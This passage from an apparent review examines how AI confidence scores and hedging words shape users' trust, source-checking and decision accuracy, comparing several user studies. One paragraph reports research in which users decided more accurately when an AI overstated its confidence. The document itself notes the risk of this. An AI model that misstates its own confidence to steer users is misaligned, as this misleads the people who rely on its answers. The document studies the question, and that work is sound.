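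People don't reliably report whether a warning made them check. In Kim and colleagues' three AI groups, people said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources.

### What confidence scores do

Experiments with confidence scores have also produced mixed results. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with AI advice, and well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. Logic puzzles are a favourable case for confidence scores, because someone who doubts the advice can work through the puzzle again.

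Confidence scores help less when users have no good alternative to the AI's answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which scores helped people adjust their trust but did not, on their own, improve the decisions that people and the AI made together. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* discusses what appears to be the same result, from Zhang and colleagues, and explains it by noting that people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that expressing confidence in words also improved users' beliefs but not their accuracy, so replacing the scores with words would probably not have solved the problem.

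Calibrated scores do not always lead to the most accurate decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes research in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This can happen when people would otherwise reject too much good advice. Overstating confidence is risky for a chatbot, however, because Zhou and colleagues' participants recovered slowly from an overconfident assistant.

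People may also give more weight to an AI's record than to its stated confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin, whose work both reviews appear to cover, found that stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was right, but the accuracy people had observed had more influence on whether they accepted it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, found that confidence did not strongly predict users' decisions to switch and that its influence depended on the quality of the explanation. Chatbot users seldom get feedback after every answer, so they may know little about the chatbot's accuracy and depend more on the wording or number it uses to state confidence.

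### Words, numbers or both

Kim, Zhou, Steyvers, Xu and their colleagues tested words, while *Too Sure for Our Own Good* tested scores. Comparing their effect sizes would not show which format is better, because the tasks, the AI's accuracy and the users' alternatives all differed. A direct test would give three groups the same answers with the same confidence, stated as a word for one group, a number for another and both for the third. It would also let participants check the answers, and measure belief, reliance and final accuracy separately.

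Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words alone, numbers alone, and words with numbers on 1,202 people. They used a standard scale for expert judgments, not AI answers. Both formats with numbers produced closer agreement with the scale than words alone on all three measures, and made it easier for people to tell low probabilities from high ones. This is good evidence about how well people understand probabilities, but people who understand a probability may still not act on it sensibly.

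*Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes an experiment with 200 people in Britain, designed to test whether people value an uncertain option less when its likelihood is given in words, even if they correctly understand what number the words stand for. If chatbot users behaved this way, they might check an answer marked "probably" more often than one marked "70%", even if they read "probably" as exactly 70%.

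Numeric probabilities suit a user who has to weigh how likely a mistake is against how serious it would be, if the probabilities are calibrated and vary enough to separate good answers from bad ones. But Kim and colleagues point out that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty.

Hedging words have an advantage over numbers when the user only needs to decide whether to check an answer. They are part of the sentence, so a user is less likely to overlook them than a score displayed elsewhere. But the model has to hedge selectively, or users may reject good answers along with bad ones.

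Giving both words and a number makes sense when users need a definite probability and a reason for the doubt. Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that adding words need not make a number harder to understand. But the words and the number must come from the same estimate, because a user who reads "almost certainly (65%)" has to guess which to believe.
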